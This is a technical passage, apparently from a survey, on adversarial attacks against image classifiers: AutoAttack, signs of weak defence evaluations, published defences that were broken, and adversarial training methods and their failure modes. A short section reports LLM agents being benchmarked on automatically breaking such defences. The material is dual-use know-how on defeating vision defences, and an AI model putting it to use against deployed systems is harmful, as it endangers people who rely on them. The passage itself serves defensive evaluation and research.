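where z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 200 and the others have 100 and 0, the loss is −100/200, or −0.5. Dividing all three logits by 100 gives −1/2, the same value, so large logits can no longer hide the gradient. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted form needs four. A person detector with two classes therefore cannot use this part of AutoAttack as it stands, although the tester can use the plain difference between its two logits as the loss.

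AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Reporting only the strongest attack's result would overstate the defence's robustness. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, the robust accuracy is 0%, but either attack alone would give 50%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the developers' figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, but they had restarted PGD 180 times to get it. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

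### Signs that a test is too weak

Weak tests often produce results that could not occur if the attack worked properly. The checks below come from Carlini and colleagues and from *Obfuscated Gradients*.

| Check | Result to expect | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Compare PGD with one-step FGSM | PGD fools more images | PGD is stuck, often because of gradient masking |
| Double the number of PGD steps | Accuracy stays the same | The first run stopped too early |
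| Compare white-box with black-box attacks | White-box attacks fool more images | The defence masks gradients |
| Try 10,000 or more random perturbations per image | They find nothing that PGD missed | PGD is missing easy examples |
| Increase the perturbation budget | Accuracy keeps falling | The attack has an error |
| Remove the limit on the budget | Accuracy falls to 0% | The attack has an error |
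| Fix a random defence to one random choice | The attack succeeds | Something other than randomness is blocking the attack |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | The attack succeeds | The attack itself does not work |

The first two checks are easy to confuse. One is that an attack taking many small steps should beat one taking a single large step. The other is that a PGD run that has already converged should not improve with more steps. For small colour images at ε = 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, so one stopped after a few hundred provides little evidence about the defence.

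The unlimited-budget check works because, at ε = 0.5 under ℓ∞, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. The original evaluation of one defence based on generative models included attacks on handwritten digits at this budget, but accuracy did not fall to 0%. That result alone showed that the attacks were faulty.

Tramèr and colleagues later found a simpler weakness in the same defence. Its random estimates varied so much that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified. A camera submits images repeatedly by default, and at 30 frames a second, a 5% error rate that is independent from frame to frame gives a 79% chance of at least one wrong label in any given second.

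Thermometer encoding showed the third sign in its developers' own results. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. An attacker with full knowledge could also use the other model's examples, so the true robust accuracy had to be below 80%.

A sound report also gives clean accuracy and every attack setting, including the number of steps. If the defence rejects suspicious inputs, the report should give the share of ordinary images the defence rejects at each threshold. Carlini and colleagues warn against following such a list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not pass them all.

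### Three rounds of re-evaluation

Published defences have a poor record when other researchers attack them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial examples. They broke all ten, both with and without full access to the model, by choosing a suitable loss for each one. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know about them. The detectors' developers had found differences between adversarial and natural images, but these were specific to the attacks they had used.

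The second study, *Obfuscated Gradients*, covered all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets their developers had set. The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, rebuilds an image with a generative model before classifying it, and it kept 55% accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients both used forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that budget.

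Tramèr and colleagues reported that the share of developers running adaptive attacks on their own defences rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defences from major conferences and broke every one, using no new techniques and simpler attacks than the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one, or maximised a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

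One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs (10% of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps, about two million gradient computations per image. The developers had reported robust accuracy of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. The attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%, so adding the defence had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

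Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their 2020 result does not show what share of all defences would fail. The 2018 study gives a better idea of that share because it covered a whole class of papers from one conference. The 2020 result does show that a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence that a defence works, since the developers of nearly all 13 had run one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which developers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It names adversarial training and a family of defences backed by mathematical proofs as withstanding these attacks, though with serious limits.

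### Where AutoAttack misses

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, lists each model's AutoAttack result beside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it. The entries below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or very close to it. MeanSparse appears twice because its developers applied it to two different networks.

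| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack that gave the lower figure | Underlying network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD, plus Square Attack restarted 30 times | Not listed |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack, plus examples made on the underlying network | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, first network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA | 73.71% |
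| MeanSparse, second network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA | 71.07% |

The 7.40% figure for k-winners-take-all comes from a different network than the two Tramèr and colleagues attacked. AutoAttack's results on that network were already a warning sign, because the black-box Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.44%, while the best white-box attack lowered it only to 32.34%. Running Square Attack with more restarts was therefore an obvious next step.

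The other three entries are more worrying for a developer who wants to improve an existing model. Stable Neural ODE and MeanSparse each add a component to a network that adversarial training has already made robust. Under AutoAttack, the additions appeared to gain between 1 and 4.7 percentage points. Under attacks suited to the added component, all three models did slightly worse than the networks they were built on, though the smallest loss, 0.6 points, is too small to matter much. Anyone who adds a filter or an extra layer to a robust model should at least test it with adversarial examples made on the original model, which takes little extra effort.

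### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own attack. Language models that write and run code have since made this less certain. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could break 75 defences when given the code for each. Of these, 51 were research implementations from 46 papers, and 24 were simplified versions written for a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy.

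In the preprint, released in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The 13% is uncertain because the count is six of 51 in the text but nine in a figure caption. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

In the preprint, the agent worked in stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and a PGD attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the model never correctly identified a fix. It also invented functions that did not exist in older software, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

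The version presented at the ICML conference that summer (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger results, with a combination of agents breaking 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. The best single model named in its abstract, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are best read as a lower bound on what an attacker can now automate.

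In the preprint, one attempt by an agent to break a defence cost about $0.50 to $3.75, depending on the model. At that price, a device maker can reasonably run an agent before paying an expert. A successful attack saves the expert's time, but the maker learns little from a failed one, since most of the real defences that the agents could not break were protected by awkward code or masked gradients, which would not stop a skilled attacker for long.

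### Whether weak testing slowed progress

In *Position*, a paper mainly about language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a decade of work has made slow progress even on small pixel perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem. They say that insufficiently rigorous evaluations have often held the field back. If researchers can't tell which defences work, they build on ones that don't and compare new ideas with false figures.

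In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 25 models without random components on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. One was the original adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Seven of the other 24 had a higher reported robust accuracy than that model but a lower one under AutoAttack. A developer choosing by reported robust accuracy would have picked the model with the highest figure, 68.7%, which was one of the weaker models under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 36.45%, while the model of Mądry and colleagues, published two years earlier, kept 44.04%.

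Few researchers were checking such claims. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, one re-evaluated earlier ones. Checking also took a lot of work. For *Obfuscated Gradients*, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

Weak testing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the problem is hard even when researchers measure it properly. Robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 44.04% for the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues to 73.71% for the best model of 2024. A 2019 model had already reached 59.53%, so researchers made about half of that gain before AutoAttack appeared as a common test in 2020. But the 2024 model, a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, still misclassifies more than a quarter of tiny photographs under changes of 8/255.

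## How to train a model on adversarial examples

When other researchers re-evaluated published defences, most lost nearly all of their robust accuracy, but adversarial training kept much of its own. In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack before each weight update. If that attack is too weak, or training runs for too long, the network can end up with little or no robustness.

### Why random noise is no substitute

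Developers already alter training images at random by cropping them, blurring them or adding noise. This practice, called augmentation, prepares a network for fog, poor focus and noisy sensors. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit of 27 methods for making vision models robust. It lists all five of the toolkit's augmentation methods as suited to natural changes and none as suited to attacks.

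The linear detector from the first section shows why. Random changes of 8/255 per pixel value typically shift its total by about 0.017, whereas an attack of the same size shifts it by 0.96. A detector that learns to keep its total 0.05 above zero can withstand a random shift three times the typical size, but the attack still defeats it easily. To shift the total as far as the attack does, noise would have to change each value by about 1.74, and the whole range from black to white is only 1.

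Deep networks are not linear, but they also show this gap between random and adversarial perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was considerably lower at random points than at the perturbations PGD found within the same budget. Standard image classifiers train with heavy augmentation, such as blending two photographs or erasing random patches, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) still describes such models as clearly not robust to attack.

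### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss the attacker can cause within the budget:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over images x and their correct labels y. The maximum sits inside the average, so every image gets its own perturbation. Finding that perturbation is the attacker's problem, and choosing θ is the developer's. Neither has an exact solution for a deep network, so the developer approximates the inner one with PGD:

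```
for each epoch (one pass over the training images):
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ ← random values between −ε and +ε
        repeat k times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            δ ← clip δ to the range −ε to +ε
            δ ← clip δ so that x + δ is a valid image
        θ ← θ − (learning rate) · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
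```

The weights stay fixed during the k attack steps and are updated in the last line, with the perturbation held fixed. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, the update still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the perturbation really is the worst one for the weights before the update. Networks meet neither condition exactly, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily.

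PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so a low training loss may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack used in training has stopped working. If the maximum were exact, a low enough loss would prove that no allowed change could fool the network on its training images.

### What the attack steps cost

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. A batch with k attack steps therefore needs k + 1 passes in each direction, compared with one in standard training, so training with k = 7 takes eight times as long.

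*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings that support this. On one consumer graphics card, an epoch of CIFAR-10 took 104.94 seconds with seven steps, 25.36 seconds with one, and 13.08 seconds with "free" adversarial training, a ratio of about 8 to 2 to 1. The free method uses the same pass to update both the image and the weights, so an epoch takes about as long as in ordinary training.

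The number of epochs matters as much as the number of steps. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy with seven-step training in 17.5 minutes, while the original code of Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours on the same hardware. Wong and colleagues used a different network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cut the run from 205 epochs to 10. Replacing the seven steps with one cut the time further to 6.3 minutes.

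The time saved by one-step training is seldom worth much for an embedded model. In longer runs by Wong and colleagues, one-step training took 12 minutes and gave 46.06% robust accuracy, while seven-step training took 69 minutes and gave 50.69%. A developer shipping thousands of cameras can usually spare the extra hour. One-step training makes more sense for large image collections or for training dozens of candidate networks.

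### Choosing the budget and the number of steps

The budget ε should come from the threat model, but the network limits how much robustness is achievable. Robust accuracy falls as the budget grows, even when the developer trains for the larger budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports robust accuracy of 50.48% at ε = 8/255 and 30.65% at 16/255 for ten-step training on CIFAR-10.

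Adversarial training can fail completely on small networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. This is a serious risk on a microcontroller, which only has room for a small network. A developer who sees this failure can lower the perturbation budget, or start with a small budget and raise it over the first epochs, a warm-up that Singh and colleagues report from an earlier recipe for ImageNet. Small networks do not always fail, since Mao and colleagues trained the compact EfficientNet-B0 to about the same robust accuracy on ImageNet as the much larger ResNet-50.

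The step size α has to suit the number of steps. For ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel value by 14 levels, almost the full 16 between the lower and upper limits, so a poor random start does little harm. They found no reason to restart the attack several times on one batch, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up. Later recipes use between two and ten steps. Singh and colleagues trained on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 with two steps of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step training can collapse at larger ε in the same way as one-step training.

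### The TRADES loss

The basic loop trains only on altered images. TRADES, a widely used alternative from 2019, splits the loss into a part for accuracy and a part for stability:

CE(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(x) ln(pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ)), which is zero when the two lists are identical. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class, "person", a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. The stability part adds 1.36 to the loss with β = 6 and 0.68 with β = 3.

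The second part never uses the correct label, so it doesn't penalise a network that gives the same wrong output for an image and its perturbed versions. The attack inside it needs a random start because the divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero and gives the first step no direction.

Raising β is meant to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, but it can lower the first with little effect on the second. Wu, Song and colleagues tried values from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of the image with one another (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, AAAI 2025). Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and ended at 70.69% with β = 6. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for a large convolutional network, so a developer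 should repeat the sweep for each new design, starting from the low end.

It is also unclear how much TRADES improves on the basic loop. Its developers reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reported 57.7% for the basic loop, using the same network design and attack and keeping the best weights from the run. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from when training stopped. TRADES is still convenient for developers who can't accept a large loss of clean accuracy, because they can use β to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy directly.

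### More data, better starting weights and averaging

Extra images have the largest measured effect of all these choices. Wu and colleagues used 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, and varied their share of the training data:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
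| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so a small convolutional network may gain less from extra data. The maker of a traffic-sign camera would also need a generator that produces realistic road scenes with correct labels. Unlabelled photographs are a cheaper source. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training set and used an ordinary classifier to label them. The best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, rose from about 53% to 59.8%.

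Adversarial training can start from an ordinary trained model with almost no extra work, since the developer usually has one already. Singh and colleagues compared this with starting from random weights for six networks on ImageNet. Starting from trained weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4. Pretraining on a larger collection of images brought no further benefit. The trained weights also let them use heavy augmentation during adversarial training, which had made one network fail when it started from random weights. Heavy augmentation then added about 5 points of robust accuracy for two networks and hardly changed the other four. Augmentation can therefore help adversarial training, although it cannot replace it. Even the smallest of these networks are far too large for a microcontroller, so a developer should check the gain on the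 model that will run on the device.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and moves it slightly towards the current weights w after each update:

w̄ ← τ·w̄ + (1 − τ)·w

With τ = 0.9995, the copy averages roughly the last 2,000 updates. The device stores only one set of weights, so the method adds nothing to its memory use or running time. Singh and colleagues found that averaging had little or no effect on robust accuracy. The averaged copy is more useful as a backup, because it can remain usable after a collapse that ruins the current weights.

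### Choosing the loss for an object detector

A classifier gives the attacker one loss to raise. An object detector has several, since for each object it must predict a box, a class and a confidence score. Its training loss is a sum such as

L = L_confidence + L_class + L_box

An attack on the whole sum may use its budget on errors that don't matter. Shifting a box by a few pixels raises L_box, but the driver still sees the stop sign on the display. The terms can also have gradients of opposite sign. If the gradient at one pixel value is +0.3 for the class term and −0.5 for the box term, the sum is −0.2. The attacker then lowers that value, which makes the box worse and the class prediction better.

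The loss term to attack depends on the threat model. To hide a sign, an attacker must lower the confidence of every box around it, so training should include perturbations that raise L_confidence on images with signs. To create a false sign, the attacker must raise the confidence of a box where there is no sign, so training should also include attacked images of empty roadside. If both class and box errors matter, the developer can run a separate attack on each term and train on the version with the higher total loss. With seven steps per attack, this takes 15 forward and backward passes per batch plus two forward passes for the comparison, about twice the computation of the basic loop.

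### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

One-step training uses FGSM in place of PGD, and its early versions often produced networks with no robustness. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion plotted, it happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who watched only the training loss would think the network had improved.

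FGSM takes one full-length step, which is the best possible attack only if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this alignment with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The loss surface had become so curved that the single step landed on a harmless point, and from then on the network was training on easy images. PGD still found dangerous perturbations by taking shorter steps.

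Small networks can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. When they set that filter to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify a filter with this effect in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point prevents the collapse in many runs. The table compares this with other simple changes on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a ResNet-18 and the same 50-step PGD test. The third row comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, and the others come from Wong and colleagues.

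| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 38.86% |
| One step of 7/255, no random start, stopped early | 45.35% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by showing the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every perturbation in ten-step training to the extreme values −ε and +ε. Robust accuracy barely changed, at 50.64% instead of 50.48%, so variety was not essential. They argued that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation. A shorter step stays in the region where the gradient is still reliable. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random point gives a perturbation about as long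 as a step of 7/255 without a random start, and the third and fourth rows of the table are almost equal.

This explanation fits the limits of the random start, which worked up to ε = 9/255 in their tests but gave 0% at 10/255. The random start can also fail when training runs longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Collapse is much less likely at small budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255, and no collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255.

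### Repairs for one-step training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine between the two gradients. It prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs and at budgets of up to 32/255. However, the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. One-step training already takes twice as long as ordinary training, so GradAlign takes about six times as long, close to the eight times that seven-step PGD takes.

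Repairs that need less computation either change the attack or intervene only when robust accuracy collapses. N-FGSM, as *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes it, uses stronger random noise and does not clip the perturbation to the budget. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a few batches of PGD training at the point of collapse let a network recover, even without random starts. Robust accuracy then dipped and recovered several times during the run.

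Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to training perturbations that lower the loss when they should raise it. A few of these perturbations appear before the overfitting sets in, and penalising them prevented it with negligible extra computation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. On this view, the network learns to recognise the FGSM pattern and neglects the object.

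Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights instead, saving them and their running average every 100 batches. Pan then measured the loss and robust accuracy along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line, while robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. The training loss therefore did almost nothing to pull the weights back. The running average kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

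In Pan's method, the developer runs ten-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch and, if robust accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, replaces the weights with their average. The averaged weights must themselves be robust, which plain FGSM training does not ensure, so Pan added two loss terms that penalise differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs with this loss collapsed without the reset, but all four runs with the reset avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the method scored 0.25 points higher than the multi-step comparison with roughly half the computation. The margin is small and Pan took the comparison figures from a published benchmark, so the result mainly suggests that one-step training can match multi-step training, not that it is better.

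Pan also shows that a check with too few steps can miss the collapse. While the network was collapsing, its robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86% on a three-step PGD test, but a ten-step test showed it failing. Wong and colleagues caught the collapses in their runs with five steps on a single batch of training images, but ten steps are safer. The collapse took only 75 batches, so a check at the end of each epoch usually comes too late to prevent it, and the developer needs a saved copy of the weights to return to.

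### Robust overfitting in longer runs

Multi-step training avoids the sudden collapse at ordinary budgets, but its robust accuracy on new images gradually declines if training runs too long. In ordinary deep learning, developers often train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images keeps improving or at least holds steady. Rice and colleagues found that doing this in adversarial training is harmful. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. By the end of the run it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on adversarial training images was still falling. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, further training of a published model lowered robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. The same decline occurs with TRADES and one-step training.

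The two failures look different if the developer plots the right curves:

| Curve | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy | Jumps suddenly | No sudden jump |
| PGD accuracy on training images | Falls to about 0% within an epoch or so | Keeps rising |
| PGD accuracy on held-out images | Falls to about 0% at the same time | Declines over many epochs, usually after a cut in the learning rate |

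They also need separate remedies. GradAlign prevented the collapse, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion still saw robust accuracy fall slightly when they trained for more than 30 epochs.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this and compared it with other common treatments, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

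| Treatment | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Penalty on the sum of squared weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (erasing a random square) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

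For early stopping, the first figure is for weights chosen using 1,000 held-out images, which were enough to come within 0.2 points of the best possible choice. Only the extra images improved the best result by much. Even with them, robust accuracy swung widely from epoch to epoch, so the developer still had to pick a good one. Changing the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother but lowered the peak. Larger networks were more robust overall but declined in the same way.

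Very large amounts of data may remove the problem. Wu and colleagues trained without early stopping and tested the final weights. With their 50 million synthetic images, increasing training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. This suggests that a shortage of data causes much of the problem, although they did not test this directly.

Few device makers have that many images, so they should check robust accuracy after every epoch. The check adds less than 3% to the computation, since ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images takes about 11,000 image passes, while an epoch of seven-step training on the other 49,000 takes 392,000. The held-out images must be separate from the final test set, because choosing the best epoch on the test images would inflate the reported result.

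## What adversarial training gains, what it costs and where it stops

Adversarial training can raise a classifier's accuracy on adversarially altered small photographs from zero to more than 70%. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones, and it protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training.

### The record on standard tests

The CIFAR figures below come from a copy of RobustBench made in April 2026. The ImageNet figures come from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), who checked them for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The best CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, or under another attack if that has given a lower figure.

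| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a large vision transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

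The ImageNet tests used half the budget, so their results are of little use for comparing ImageNet with CIFAR. The tests also used only 1,000 images, so the margin of error is about three points either way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives very similar figures for the top-ranked ImageNet model, 78.80% and 62.12%.

The CIFAR-10 record has stood since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of a different family of robust networks, calls it the state of the art. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the record may have lasted partly because fewer models have been submitted.

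### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the problem. They trained eight networks of the same family, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images by using seven versions of their image generators. They then fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one formula is

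L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is the test loss, which combines clean and adversarial performance. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Poorer synthetic images raise both B and E, so adding more of them helps less and the loss levels off at a higher value.

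The formula also predicted the loss on image sets left out of the fitting. It suggested that the previous record-holding network was too large and was trained on too few images. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving a network from its most efficient size adds only about 10% to the training computation needed to reach the same loss. This is useful for embedded devices, because the developer trains the network once but the device runs it on every frame. However, the smallest network they studied would take up about 6 MB in 8-bit form, several times the flash memory of a typical microcontroller, so their estimate may not hold for networks that fit on one.

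The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. The record model took a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many. The prediction extrapolates too far to locate the limit precisely, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. It is much better evidence that gaining the next few percentage points will take a lot more computation.

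### When the attack changes what the picture shows

After AutoAttack altered the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the record model misclassified 2,629 of them. Bartoldson and colleagues showed those images to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. The people labelled about 64% correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The people's accuracy was 25% higher on the unaltered versions, so the attack had made the images harder for them too.

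The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would score 90.46% on the full set, close to the ceiling that the formula predicts. This agreement is suggestive at most, because the estimate assumes that people would correctly label every image the model got right and is based on three people who knew the purpose of the study.

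On small images, an attack budget of 8/255 can change how people label the picture, even though it sounds imperceptible. A 32×32-pixel picture of a deer contains little detail, and an attack on a robust model tends to change the detail that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the same effect on larger photographs but do not know how common it is there. A developer can check by asking a few people to label a sample of the attacked test images. If they often disagree with the original labels, the budget is too large for the task.

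### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have achieved. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy was on average. The last column includes only comparisons between networks of the same design.

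| Test set and budget | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
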